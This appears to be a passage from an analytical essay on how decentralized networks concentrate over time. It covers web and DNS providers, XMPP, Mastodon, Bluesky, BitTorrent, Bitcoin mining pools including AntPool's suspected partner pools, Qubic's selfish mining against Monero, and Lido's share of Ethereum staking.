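The web is open in much the same way as email. Anyone can publish a site from their own computer without anyone's approval, but most site owners rent the services they need. A hosting company stores the site, and a content delivery network keeps copies near visitors and absorbs attacks. A DNS provider tells browsers where to find the site, and a certificate authority vouches for its identity. Nottingham notes that a content delivery network can do its job with a fraction of the money and energy each owner would need to do the same alone.

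The DNS layer has a few large suppliers and many small ones. *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) found about 3,000 companies managing DNS entries for the million most popular domains. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the ten largest served 30 percent of the domains on average, with a one-day peak of 39 percent. The paper calls this strong evidence of centralization, but a market in which ten companies share 30 percent has an HHI below 1,000. The three-month study is also too short to show whether the ten companies' share was rising over the years.

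How concentrated the web is also varies greatly between countries, according to *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), which measured hosting, DNS, top-level domains and certificate authorities in 150 of them. Countries that rely on regional companies usually have a less concentrated web, but in many of them those companies rival the global giants in market share. A government that moves its country's websites from a foreign supplier to a domestic one may transfer control without making it less concentrated.

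Outages show dependence more directly than market shares do. On October 20, 2025, an automated system at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, left one of its main database services in Northern Virginia without a working DNS entry. Other Amazon services needed that database, and failures spread to games, banks, shops, some blockchain services and the encrypted messenger Signal. On November 18, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest content delivery networks. Visitors to many sites, including X and ChatGPT, got error messages for hours. The owners of the affected sites were mostly not at fault and could do little except wait.

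Both companies had spare machines. Two years earlier, Nottingham had warned that large cloud companies build in many redundant parts but usually run them with the same code, control system and administrative habits, any of which can cause a widespread failure. The outages illustrate Buterin's distinction between architectural and political decentralization, because in each case many computers in many places followed one company's faulty instruction.

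Nottingham would judge such dependence by how easily customers can switch suppliers or use two at once. A site of plain pages can move in a day, but one that relies on a particular company's databases and security tools may need months of work. The web therefore supports the construction claim, but whether it stays decentralized depends on which kind of site owners build.

The web also had a design change that took power away from intermediaries. Under the early rules for web traffic, a network operator could insert its own equipment between a reader and a site without telling either, and could read and change the pages. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, ended this for most purposes. An intermediary now needs the consent of the reader or the site to read or change pages, and otherwise sees only basic routing information. Content delivery networks still often handle decrypted pages, but with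 the site owner's permission.

### How Google left an open chat network

XMPP, an instant messaging protocol, works much like email. Anyone can run a server, and users of different servers can chat if the operators allow it. Google released Google Talk, a chat service built on XMPP, in 2005 and opened it to other companies' servers the next year. For a time, a person on a small university server could chat easily with Gmail users.

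In 2013 Google introduced Hangouts to replace Google Talk. Hangouts did not exchange messages with outside servers, so as Google Talk users moved over, their contacts on other servers could no longer message them without opening a Google account. Google broke no rule, since XMPP has never required anyone to federate. WhatsApp had meanwhile built its service on a modified version of XMPP and never opened it to outside servers.

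Nottingham uses XMPP to show that federation is voluntary, though he does not discuss Google by name. Many of the largest services that adopted the protocol never connected to others or stopped doing so, and some deliberately kept their users inside a single service. XMPP still works, and people still run servers that exchange messages with each other. This case is consistent with the construction claim but contradicts the durability claim, because the network had no way to stop its largest member from leaving.

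Email could in principle close in the same way, but Google and Microsoft still accept mail from servers run by others. The most likely reason is timing. Google dropped federation in chat when doing so lost it only a modest number of outside contacts, whereas a company that cut its email customers off from other providers now would make its own product nearly useless. An open network appears safest when even its largest member still needs the others, as is still the case with email.

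### Newer designs for social networks and files

Several newer networks were designed with this history in mind. Mastodon, released in 2016, is a social network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Users can move to another server and keep their followers, though their old posts have generally stayed behind. By early 2024 it had roughly 10,000 servers and 1.8 million monthly users.

The number of Mastodon servers doesn't show how users are distributed among them. The nonprofit that develops Mastodon also runs the largest server, mastodon.social. Newcomers had long complained that they had to choose a server before they understood what one was, so in 2023 the official app began to offer mastodon.social as the default. This made it easier to join but also strengthened the largest server. A network can therefore become more concentrated because its developers are trying to help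 users, even without a profit motive.

There is a larger imbalance between Mastodon and Threads, a social network from Facebook's parent company Meta. Meta claimed 130 million monthly users for Threads at about the same time, and has gradually connected it to the protocol that Mastodon uses. If the two networks fully joined, Meta would serve nearly all of their users. It could then disconnect with little loss to itself, much as Google did.

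Bluesky, another social network, separates storing posts from distributing them. An account's posts can sit on any storage server, including one at home, and the user can move them without losing followers. Storage is cheap, but gathering posts from all the servers into one stream, indexing them and turning them into feeds is expensive. Bluesky's developers published the rules and much of the software so that others could do this work too, but in the network's early years the Bluesky company did it for nearly everyone. A user could move all of their data off the company's servers and still depend on the company for their posts to be seen. How durable Bluesky's decentralization is therefore depends on whether anyone else will pay to distribute posts.

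IPFS, a network for storing files, has a similar gap. It finds a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so any computer with a copy can supply it and a reader can check that nobody has altered it. But a file becomes unavailable if no one keeps a copy online, so many publishers pay a company to store their files in a commercial data center. Many readers also fetch files through a company's website because they have never installed IPFS. Readers who check the fingerprint can still detect an altered file.

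### What has lasted

BitTorrent is probably the most durable open network for ordinary users. Since 2001 it has let people download large files in pieces from one another. Anyone who downloads a piece can pass it on, so a popular file gains suppliers as demand grows. Film and music companies have won court cases against several of the sites that list files, but people kept sharing through other sites. Later versions also let computers find each other without a central directory. BitTorrent therefore supports all three claims unusually well, including the power claim, because well-funded opponents tried and failed to stop it.

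BitTorrent's success has limits that matter for d/acc. It does one simple job, and its participants don't have to agree on shared facts such as who owns a coin. Rare files become unavailable when the last person with a copy goes offline. Most people find files through a few search sites, so those sites are a point of control even though nobody controls the transfers. BitTorrent's resistance to outside control protects lawful users, but it has also protected large-scale copyright infringement, and a network that no one can stop will carry dangerous instructions as well as vaccine recipes.

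Email users have also kept the right to change provider, if they own their domain. A domain's owner can edit its MX record and move to a new company while keeping the same addresses. People with gmail.com addresses cannot, because Google owns that domain. Many owners who were free to choose have moved to the largest providers. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues found that most US government domains that left Google between late 2019 and 2021 went to Microsoft. Freedom to leave does not prevent concentration, but it limits what a provider can do to customers who own their domains. It gives less protection to people who must write to that provider's users.

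The standards have been the most stable part of email and the web. They remain public, and a newcomer can still build a mail server or a browser without asking a company's permission. When a dominant company fails its users, a competitor can start from a working network instead of building one from nothing.

### Can good standards keep a system open?

Nottingham defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" an internet function. He thinks open standards are necessary to prevent this but not sufficient, because many of the causes are economic, legal or social. Like the P2P Foundation essay on "whack-a-mole centralization", he warns that control often moves to another layer, such as governance or software.

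He does not want engineers to treat all centralization as a flaw. The DNS needs a single authoritative list of top-level names, or the same address might lead to different places. ICANN oversees that list, with representatives of governments, companies and users. Including all these groups makes it harder for any one of them to take over, though critics reject ICANN's authority, and any such body risks capture by the interests it governs.

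For everything else, Nottingham advises making standards complete enough that users can replace one supplier with another, and simple enough that several groups can afford to write the software. Standards should let a third party into a conversation only when a participant asks for it, and should show that party no more than its task requires. HTTPS does both. He also warns against standards so flexible that they do little until a vendor adds its own extensions. With SOAP, a protocol for exchanging data between programs, powerful vendors could require their preferred additions. Standards bodies cannot force companies to adopt any of this, so he looks to laws that require interoperability.

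David Rosenthal is more pessimistic. He is a computer scientist who cofounded LOCKSS, a Stanford program that helps libraries preserve digital publications by keeping and comparing many copies. He argues from history that full decentralization is unattainable, and that successful systems that aim for it develop forces that centralize them again.

One of his examples is his own project, LOCKSS, a preservation system for libraries. The team designed a simple protocol in the hope that several groups would write software for it, but the rest of the system was so complicated that nearly every library ran Stanford's version. The team also released its code freely to attract outside programmers, but libraries had little money or expertise to spare, and Stanford did most of the work. When grants ran out, users had to pay, so the program needed to control who could join. The largest publishers never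 accepted the open network and eventually funded a closed one with about a dozen big libraries.

Rosenthal then gives a general reason to expect such outcomes, at least in networks that anyone can join and whose members must agree on a shared record. Such a network has to make participation expensive, or someone could swamp it with fake identities. Participants will not bear that expense for long unless the network pays them. Once it does, larger operators, with their lower costs per unit, earn more and can expand further. Small participants gradually drop out or combine. The argument does not depend on bad intentions, and better cryptography would not change it.

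The same economics apply more loosely to email and the web, where a big company can spread the cost of spam filters or data centers over millions of customers. Axios gives a short history in *Decentralization crusades are the internet's "Groundhog Day"*. Personal computers weakened IBM, and Microsoft came to dominate offices. The web displaced closed services such as AOL, and Google became the main way into it. The social web unsettled news and entertainment companies and produced Facebook. These cases were hand-picked because a giant did emerge, so they can't show how often one does. But pessimists tend to overlook that each open technology weakened a powerful incumbent before a new one took its place.

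BitTorrent is the best objection to Rosenthal's broader claim, and his own reasoning helps explain why it has stayed decentralized. Its users keep no shared record, so they gain little from false identities, and the network can run without payments that would reward size. Email is a partial exception. Its largest providers have grown for years, but after more than four decades, servers that domain owners run themselves still attract about as many lookups as Microsoft's. The record supports a strong tendency toward concentration wherever size lowers costs, but not the claim that every open system ends up under the control of a few.

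Rosenthal also partly avoids the systems he criticizes. He runs a personal mail server, and every month he downloads a full copy of what he keeps with Google so that he can leave. He doubts many people will do the same. He is retired, has the skills and does not need an online audience to earn a living.

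## Why is Bitcoin mining run through a few pools?

Rosenthal's argument implies that a network that pays people to take part will come to depend on its largest participants. Bitcoin mining is the longest-running test of that prediction on a blockchain. The software pays whoever adds a block 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees on the block's transactions, and anyone with a suitable machine can compete to add one. Yet nearly all miners work through a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' computing power, divides the rewards among them and usually chooses what goes into their blocks.

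### Why miners join pools

Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that somebody solves it about every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. A miner with 0.001 percent of all computing power can therefore expect to find about 0.53 blocks a year. Each guess is independent, so the chance of finding no block in a year is e^(−0.53), or about 59 percent. The chance of finding none in two years is 35 percent, and the miner has to pay for electricity the whole time.

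A pool gives miners a steadier income. Its operator assembles a candidate block, called a template, and sends each miner the data needed to work on it. The template assigns the reward to the pool, so a miner who finds a solution cannot keep the reward. Miners also send in near misses, which solve an easier version of the puzzle and show how much work each has done. The operator pays them in proportion to that work, minus a fee. The miner in this example would earn about 0.0045 bitcoin a day before fees.

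*Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and Li, 2019) calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, joining a pool is worth more than twice as much to a cautious miner as mining alone. Pools had about 5 percent of Bitcoin's computing power in June 2011 and almost all of it by late 2015.

Large pools also have an advantage because luck affects their income less. A pool with 1 percent of computing power finds about 10 blocks a week, but that number typically varies by 3 either way, or nearly a third of the pool's income. For a pool with 30 percent, the typical variation is about 6 percent. Most of the largest pools with a known payment method use "full pay per share", according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. They pay miners a set amount for each near miss, even if the pool finds no blocks. Miners like this, but the operator needs enough money to survive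 a bad run.

### Cheap power, better chips and the economists' dispute

Bitcoin miners once used ordinary computers but now need ASICs, chips built only to solve Bitcoin's puzzle. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* describes Bitmain as the world's dominant maker of these chips. Bitmain also owns AntPool, the second-largest pool and the default choice for many of its partners. A dominant supplier can decide who gets the newest machines first, which could give it power over miners even if they switch pools freely.

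Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) used a simple model to show that small cost advantages can produce large differences in miners' share of mining. Miners compete for a fixed prize. Miner i buys computing power qᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives the fraction qᵢ / Σqⱼ of the prize. Each new machine reduces the earnings of the machines its owner already has, so the largest miners gain least from expanding. If all miners have the same costs, they end up with equal shares.

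When miners' costs differ, miner i's share of computing power is 1 − cᵢ/c*, where cᵢ is its cost and c* is the cost above which mining isn't worthwhile. If one of ten miners pays 20 percent less than the rest, its share rises from 10 percent to about 27 percent, and each of the others' shares falls to about 8 percent. More generally, a miner whose costs are 20 percent below an active competitor's must hold at least 20 percent of all computing power.

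Economies of scale concentrate mining further. If rewards grow in proportion to qᵢ^α, with α above 1, at most α/(α − 1) miners can stay in business. Even a very slight advantage, with α at 100/99, limits the world to 100 miners. Arnosti and Weinberg conclude that concentration is a natural result of Bitcoin's incentives. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) finds that richer miners collect more of the rewards and that a miner with better equipment or cheaper electricity supplies much of the computing power, though competition weakens the advantage of wealth.

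Cong and his coauthors argue that pools need not keep growing. Two miners find no more blocks together than they would apart, so a pool does not produce more cheaply as it grows. A miner can also get a steady income by dividing machines among several small pools. In their model, a large pool's operator takes into account that attracting more computing power makes the puzzle harder for the pool's existing members. The operator therefore charges higher fees, and the pool grows more slowly. In monthly data from 2012 to 2018, larger pools charged more and grew less in percentage terms, as the model predicts.

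The two theories are compatible because Arnosti and Weinberg explain who owns the machines, while Cong and his coauthors explain how the owners choose pools. A few companies with cheap power could own most of the machines and still spread them over many pools.

Later data supports only part of the optimistic theory. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), by the pseudonymous Bitcoin developer b10c, shows that Foundry, a US pool that opened at the end of 2020, reached 30 percent of computing power in January 2023 and then stayed near that level. That fits the prediction that no pool grows without limit. But the six largest pools' combined share was less than 65 percent in May 2017, about 75 percent from 2019 to 2022, and 90 percent in December 2023. This rise is consistent with the MIT group's finding that block production has become more concentrated since late 2021, and it is evidence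 against the durability claim.

### Pools that issue AntPool's blocks

The usual counts rely on the name each pool writes into its blocks. Three pools made more than half of all blocks in the month to mid-June 2026, according to *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by D-Central, which sells mining equipment. But several smaller pools, which b10c calls "AntPool & friends", appear to pass on AntPool's block templates under their own names. Combining the June shares of the pools currently listed on mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* changes the totals considerably.

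| | As named in the blocks | With AntPool's suspected partners grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| AntPool | 19.0% | 30.5% |
| F2Pool | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| SpiderPool | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| ViaBTC | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| MARA Pool | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| These six together | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 3 | 2 |
| HHI | 1,491 | about 2,030 |

Under the 2023 US guidelines, an HHI of 1,491 indicates moderate concentration, and the grouped figure indicates high concentration. D-Central describes 1,491 as unconcentrated because it uses an older scale. b10c's 2025 analysis found even higher concentration. AntPool's group and Foundry together had held 60 to 70 percent of computing power over the previous two years, and six pools had mined 96 to 99 percent of blocks. The 2023 figures are probably slightly too high, because b10c counted every suspected AntPool partner from the start of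 that year without knowing when each had joined.

b10c studied the instructions that pools send to miners, because blocks alone don't reveal the grouping. Miners receive a short series of codes, called Merkle branches, instead of the full list of transactions. Each code summarizes a batch of transactions, each about twice as large as the one before. If two pools send the same codes, their templates contain the same transactions in the same order.

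*Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) compares 690,000 sets of instructions recorded from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024. Its similarity score gives more weight to the codes in those instructions that cover more transactions. AntPool matched Poolin at 99 percent and BTC.com at 98 percent. Two ordinary, unrelated pools scored 1 percent, even though both chose from much the same waiting transactions. Braiins and AntPool scored 32 percent, which is too high to be chance but too low for one to be simply copying the other. Two separate computers that regularly exchange transactions could produce such a score.

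Shared mistakes are further evidence. b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025) describes four occasions on which AntPool and some of its suspected partners told miners to work on blocks that claimed too large a reward. In December 2024, for example, AntPool, Binance Pool and Poolin all claimed 3.28460944 bitcoins for an empty block when the rules allowed 3.125. Braiins and Ultimus made the same kind of error at the same time, with a slightly different amount. Independent programmers would be unlikely to make this mistake at the same time on four occasions.

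Payments also suggest a connection between the pools. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2023) reported that single transactions had moved several pools' rewards to the same addresses, and considered AntPool or a company tied to Bitmain the likely financier. In No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'*, b10c passes on speculation that Bitmain insures small pools against bad luck, on condition that they use its templates and hand over the mining rewards for later distribution. Such insurance would make sense because promising miners a fixed payment is expensive, but none of the companies involved is known to have published such a contract.

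b10c's own confidence has varied. The 2024 analysis stressed that nobody had proved a single entity was behind the pools, while the 2025 post on invalid blocks concluded that one entity operated them. Newer evidence suggests that the group doesn't always act as one. When SpiderPool mined two competing blocks in August 2026, the grouped pools did not all build on the same one, as b10c (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, reported. The developer suspects that some of them get templates from different computers that are connected to each other.

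If the grouping is right, it weakens the remedy that Cong and his coauthors describe. A miner who splits their machines among AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool to avoid depending on one operator may still be working on a single operator's templates.

### What a pool operator can and cannot do

An operator who builds block templates chooses which transactions go into them. b10c found fifteen transactions from addresses under US sanctions missing from blocks that could have included them, and concluded that F2Pool might be filtering such payments. Other pools included them in the blocks that followed. If anyone else will accept a payment, leaving it out only delays it. If Foundry and AntPool's whole group ignored a payment, the average wait for a block from a willing pool would rise from 10 minutes to about 24. To block the payment permanently, they would also have to reject every block that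 contained it and use their majority to build a longer chain without it.

An operator can also try to rewrite recent blocks. The operator pays a merchant, receives the goods and then publishes a longer version of the ledger that omits the payment. Many merchants wait for six blocks before they trust a large payment. According to b10c, a pool with 40 percent of computing power has about an even chance of outpacing the rest of the network over six blocks. AntPool's group held about 40 percent in May 2024.

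No pool can create extra coins or spend anyone else's. Spending a coin requires its owner's digital signature, and thousands of users run software that checks every block and rejects those that break the rules. In March 2025, for example, AntPool's group mistakenly spent about 35 seconds working on a block that claimed too much money. Solving it would have earned the group nothing because other computers would have rejected the block.

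Miners can leave a pool operator they distrust by changing a setting on their machines. But they have to notice a problem first, and most never see the full contents of the blocks they work on.

### Three tests of the pools' power

According to Cong, He and Li, GHash.io, a pool popular for its low fees, briefly passed 51 percent of Bitcoin's computing power in July 2014. Many users were alarmed, miners moved elsewhere, and the operator promised to keep the pool below 40 percent. Its dominance didn't last, which supports the view that the freedom to leave limits a pool's power. However, everyone could see how large GHash.io was, while AntPool's group reached a similar scale under several names, which outsiders had to discover by comparing pools' instructions.

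The block-size dispute of 2017 tested whether pools could change the rules. Bitcoin's blocks were nearly full, and users disagreed about how to make room. In May, pools with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power joined dozens of companies in a plan to adopt an upgrade called SegWit and then double the basic size limit. Many users and developers rejected the larger limit and kept running software that would refuse oversized blocks. The plan's leaders dropped the increase in November. Supporters of larger blocks had started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash, which most users did not adopt.

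The pools were able to delay SegWit, which needed signals of support in nearly all blocks, because many operators withheld theirs for months. They gave way in the summer of 2017, partly because some users threatened to reject blocks that lacked the signal. b10c's figures show that mining was at its least concentrated that May, when the two largest pools together had less than 30 percent. The pools still managed to coordinate, but users outside mining defeated the part of their plan that would have raised the block size limit.

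Qubic's action against Monero in 2025 did more damage. Monero is a currency designed to hide who pays whom, and people can mine it with ordinary computer processors. Qubic, another blockchain project, directed its members' machines to mine Monero, paid them bonuses out of the proceeds and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, checked the claim using records from Monero computers, data that Monero users had intercepted and keys that Qubic later released. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.38 percent. Its share passed half in some hours, but never over a whole day.

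Qubic nevertheless disrupted the ledger through selfish mining, in which a miner keeps a newly found block secret and starts on the next one while competitors are still working on the old one. By releasing the hidden blocks at the right time, the miner makes the competitors' blocks worthless. During the campaign, Monero's computers more often had to discard several recent blocks at once, so users could be less sure that a new payment was final.

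Qubic earned 4.0 percent fewer blocks overall through selfish mining than it would have by mining honestly. If other miners never side with the selfish miner in a tie, the tactic is profitable only above one third of computing power. Lee and Kim estimated that other miners almost never sided with Qubic, whose share averaged 28.33 percent during its ten main periods of selfish mining. Slow periods made the puzzle easier afterward, but this recovered only part of the loss. Qubic did better than honest mining in only two periods, and it had slightly more than a third of the computing power in both.

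Qubic's main purpose may not have been to profit from mining. It sold the Monero it mined to support its own token, and the campaign brought it publicity. Neither benefit is obvious in the prices, as Monero fell 1.0 percent and Qubic's token fell 43.2 percent between August 1 and October 17. But prices alone are not enough to judge what the campaign achieved.

Monero users fought back by reconstructing Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and releasing them early. Qubic then added encryption and stopped sharing the transactions needed to rebuild a block, which appeared to make its own network more centralized. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the users' efforts changed which blocks Monero accepted.

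This case shows that a pool can harm a blockchain without a majority, and Bitcoin's two largest sources of templates each supply close to one third of them. Bitcoin has some extra protection because its specialized chips have little use elsewhere, so owners who damaged confidence in Bitcoin would make their own machines less valuable. That protection is weaker against pool operators, who can direct machines they don't own.

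### Letting miners choose the transactions

Some engineers want pools to keep sharing income but stop their operators from choosing the transactions. Most pools send miners instructions through a protocol called Stratum. In its first version, the pool builds the block template. The second version, Stratum V2, has an optional feature called job declaration that lets miners build their own. OCEAN, a smaller pool, offers a similar system called DATUM. Bitcoin Optech, a group that explains Bitcoin engineering, also describes BetterHash, an earlier proposal with the same aim, and Braidpool, a design for a pool with no central operator. Braidpool's members would all have to choose their own transactions.

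Few miners use these options so far. Bitcoin Index's *Stratum V2 in 2026* estimates that 15 to 20 percent of computing power runs some version of Stratum V2, mostly for encryption and faster instructions, but this figure comes from a blog and deserves little weight. OCEAN grew from less than 1 percent of computing power in April 2025 to 2.9 percent of blocks in June 2026, but some of its miners use OCEAN's templates. DMND, a new pool, says its miners have built their own blocks since June 25, 2026. Zimmerman, a reporter at Bitcoin Magazine, argues that this shows the feature works in practice, which removes one barrier to wider use.

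The large pools have taken a first step toward offering job declaration. In May 2026, Bitcoin Magazine's *ANTPOOL, Block Inc, F2Pool, Foundry, Spiderpool, MARA Foundation & DMND Join Stratum* announced that these organizations had joined the group that maintains Stratum V2. Pools they run or are linked to made about 74 percent of June's blocks. If they all offered job declaration, most miners could choose their own transactions without changing pools, but joining does not commit them to offering it.

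Miners also have little financial reason to ask to select transactions themselves. Transaction fees made up only about 0.6 percent of the largest pool's block rewards in a week around mid-May 2026, according to Hashrate Index. A miner who selects transactions has to run and maintain extra software, and usually can't earn much more by choosing well. Miners who exclude a type of transaction on principle earn slightly less.

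The choice still matters when Bitcoin's users disagree about the rules. In mid-2026, fewer than 1 percent of blocks signaled support for BIP-110, a proposal to restrict transactions that carry other data. DMND points out that this figure mostly reflects the opinions of pool operators, because miners on the older protocol cannot set the signal themselves. DMND promises never to change a template its miners submit, but miners have to trust that promise and leave if the pool breaks it.

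Job declaration also leaves the operator in control of the money, so miners still trust the pool to divide each reward correctly. *SV2 Extensions for Payout Verification and Job Size at Scale* (NexusPool by SH, 2026) proposes an addition that would let miners check the division before anyone finds a block. Even with that check, a pool that promises fixed payments would need large reserves or an insurer.

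## Who controls staking and block building on Ethereum?

Ethereum relied on miners until September 2022, when its developers replaced them with validators, who stake ether (ETH, the network's currency) and vote on new blocks. The switch made special chips and cheap electricity irrelevant and removed most of the reason for pooling. Validators earn most of their reward from votes they cast every 6.4 minutes, so a small staker's income is nearly as steady as a large one's. Yet many owners of ether still delegate the work, and nearly all validators get their blocks from a handful of specialist firms.

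### Why stakers delegate

Running a validator takes at least 32 ETH, a computer that stays online and enough skill to keep the validator's keys safe. The deposit is locked, and withdrawing it means waiting in a queue. The cryptocurrency research firm Four Pillars points out that Ethereum's rules also include no way to delegate a deposit to somebody else's machine, so services outside the protocol began offering one.

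Lido, the largest of these services, accepts deposits of any size. Its software on the ledger pools the ether and assigns it to professional operators. Depositors receive stETH, a token that represents their deposit and its rewards. This is called liquid staking, because holders can sell stETH immediately or borrow against it while the staked ether keeps earning. Lido keeps a tenth of the rewards for its operators and treasury.

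A widely accepted staking token tends to attract more stake. A lender will take a token as collateral only if it could sell the token quickly after a default, which requires many buyers. Lenders therefore accept the token with the most holders first, which gives the next depositor a reason to choose it. A smaller staking service can charge lower fees or pay its operators better and still offer a less useful token. Unlike the mechanism Rosenthal described, this one would favor the largest service even if size did not lower its costs.

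### How Lido's share rose and fell

Fortune (2022) reported in June that depositors had put more than 4 million ETH into Lido, 32 percent of all staked ether, and that critics considered this a risk to the network. Four Pillars puts the share at 32.5 percent in May, just under the one third that would let a group of validators stall Ethereum. Lido's token holders voted that summer against capping its size.

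Lido's share fell anyway. It was more than 28 percent in 2024 and just over 24 percent in December 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *Lido Posts 23% Revenue Drop in 2025, Plans LDO Buyback* (2026), which summarizes a report from Lido's foundation. By June 2026 it was 20.7 percent, according to Four Pillars.

The cause of this fall matters because Buterin's guarded position requires cases in which people notice concentration and reduce it. Competitors credit a community campaign to keep Lido below a third. Lido, in its own report, blames exchanges, low-risk services for institutions, and rival platforms that used their own tokens to subsidize returns. Four Pillars attributes the decline to growth elsewhere, noting that the ether staked through Lido more than doubled between 2022 and 2026. But that amount has fallen recently, from 9.63 million ETH at the end of 2024 to 8.81 million a year later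 and 8.6 million in June 2026. If Lido had kept all 9.63 million, its share would still have fallen to about 23 percent, so market growth explains roughly two thirds of the decline since 2024 and withdrawals explain the rest. The campaign may have discouraged some depositors, but most of the decline looks like ordinary competition.

The decline also shows that a popular token's advantage has limits. Four Pillars reports that rival tokens grew fast enough to cut Lido's share of liquid staking from 90 to 65 percent. One of the fastest-growing came from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges already hold their customers' coins and can offer staking with a single click.

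Much of the new stake belongs to very large owners. In July 2025, Binance held 8.3 percent of all stake, the US exchange Coinbase held 6.9 percent, and unidentified validators held another 19 percent, according to ForkLog's *Lido’s Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* (2025). Bitmine, a US company that buys ether as an investment, has since staked a larger share than either exchange held then. The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026) reports that Bitmine's stake grew from 410,000 ETH in December 2025 to 5.07 million by late September 2026, nearly 12 percent of the 43.8 million ETH then staked.

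Lido's falling share is therefore weak evidence that control over staking has spread. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with operators, says that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance are "a lot scarier for the health of the network" than Lido. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is fair to ask whether a large pool with many operators is as dangerous as a single company of the same size.

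### Is a divided giant less dangerous?

In *Balance of power*, Buterin argues that Lido's 24 percent share of staked ETH worries people far less than it would if a single actor held it, because dozens of operators run Lido's validators and its stakers can veto decisions.

At the end of 2025, Lido had 36 professional operators, each running about 6,967 validators, or roughly 0.7 percent of Ethereum's total. Together they handled 91 percent of Lido's stake. Another 412 operators used a module that anyone can join with a deposit. Most were independent people or small teams, many with machines at home. Lido's token holders had capped that module at 5 percent of Lido's stake, and it had reached the cap.

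Lido reports a Gini coefficient of 0.001 among its 36 professional operators, which is almost perfect equality. That figure mainly describes how Lido allocates stake. When the operator A41 decided to close, it asked Lido to reduce its limit to zero, and another operator, Pier Two, received 3,200 extra validators to bring it level with the rest. Whoever sets these limits has power over all 36 operators, which the Gini coefficient does not measure. Some operators are also larger than their Lido business suggests, such as Figment, which also runs validators for funds and custodians.

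Ethereum's rules set three thresholds that determine what a large group of validators could do. Validators holding two thirds of the stake must vote for a block to finalize it, which makes it practically irreversible after about 13 minutes.

| Share of stake acting together | What the group can do |
|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop blocks from becoming final |
| More than half | Choose which new blocks the chain builds on, and so keep a payment out indefinitely |
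| More than two thirds | Finalize a version of the ledger that it prefers |

As on Bitcoin, no share of validators can spend other people's coins. Ethereum also has a defense that mining lacks. If blocks stop becoming final for about 26 minutes, validators who aren't voting start to lose their deposits, until those who are voting again hold two thirds of the total stake. In an extreme case, users could adopt a fork of the ledger that deletes the attackers' stake.

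Danny Ryan applied these thresholds to Lido in a 2022 essay, *The Risks of LSD* (liquid staking derivatives). He was then a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of Ethereum's development. Ryan argued that validators who control many blocks in a row can earn extra by coordinating which transactions go in and in what order. A pool above a threshold could collect that extra income, pay higher returns and attract still more stake. Having many operators would not prevent this, he argued, because the pool's governing body chooses the operators and could drop any who refused to cooperate. He asked liquid staking services to limit their own size.

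Lido gave its stakers a veto in 2025. Under the procedure described in Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing*, holders of stETH who object to a decision can lock their tokens in a contract. The decision is delayed once 1 percent of all stETH is locked. At 10 percent, the objectors trigger a "rage quit", in which they withdraw their ether while the decision stays on hold. The veto does not cover everything, since committees can pause some of Lido's contracts in an emergency and make routine changes unless holders of Lido's governance token object.

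Leaving takes time because Ethereum limits how much stake can exit each day, currently to about 57,600 ETH. A rage quit by 10 percent of Lido's stakers would take about 15 days even if nobody else were leaving, and emptying Lido would take about five months. The veto can still work because the disputed decision is delayed too.

But the veto protects stakers from Lido's token holders, whereas Ryan was concerned about harm to everyone else. If a coordinated pool earned more by excluding or exploiting other people's transactions, stakers would receive part of the profit and have little reason to object. He rejected a staker vote as a remedy for this reason, pointing out that most people who use Ethereum in the long run will not be stakers.

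Buterin's claim therefore holds better for some dangers than for others. A failed server, a police raid or a bribe affects one of Lido's operators and less than 1 percent of the network, whereas the same event at an exchange could affect everything it runs. Lido's structure gives less protection against a fault in its shared contracts or a profitable decision by its token holders. But Lido now has 20.7 percent of the stake, well below the lowest threshold, so anyone who captured it would still need partners to stall the network. Adding Bitmine's stake would bring the total to about 32 percent, and adding either large exchange's as well would take it past a third.

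Lido has also begun to separate its token from its choice of operators. *Lido V3 Technical Paper* (Pshenichnyy, Mamin and colleagues, 2025) describes vaults in which a staker chooses an operator, negotiates the terms and can still issue stETH against the deposit. This takes some power away from the body that assigns stake. It could also make stETH the standard token for stakers who would otherwise have stayed outside Lido, and a fault or loss of confidence in the token would then affect more of the network.

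### One program on half the network

Validators with different owners can still fail together if they run the same software. The campaign that Buterin cited had reduced reliance on one program, Prysm, but Lido reported that by the end of 2025 another, Lighthouse, ran on 50.95 percent of the network, up about five points in a year. This supports the version of the durability claim in which control stays dispersed only while people keep working to disperse it.

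In December 2025, just after a network upgrade, a bug in Prysm overloaded the computers running it, and the share of validators voting fell to about 75 percent. The network kept finalizing blocks because fewer than a third of validators depended on Prysm. The same bug in Lighthouse, the leading program, would have halted finality. If a program used by more than two thirds of validators had accepted an invalid block, those validators could have finalized it. They would then have had to choose between keeping a broken ledger and losing much of their deposits.

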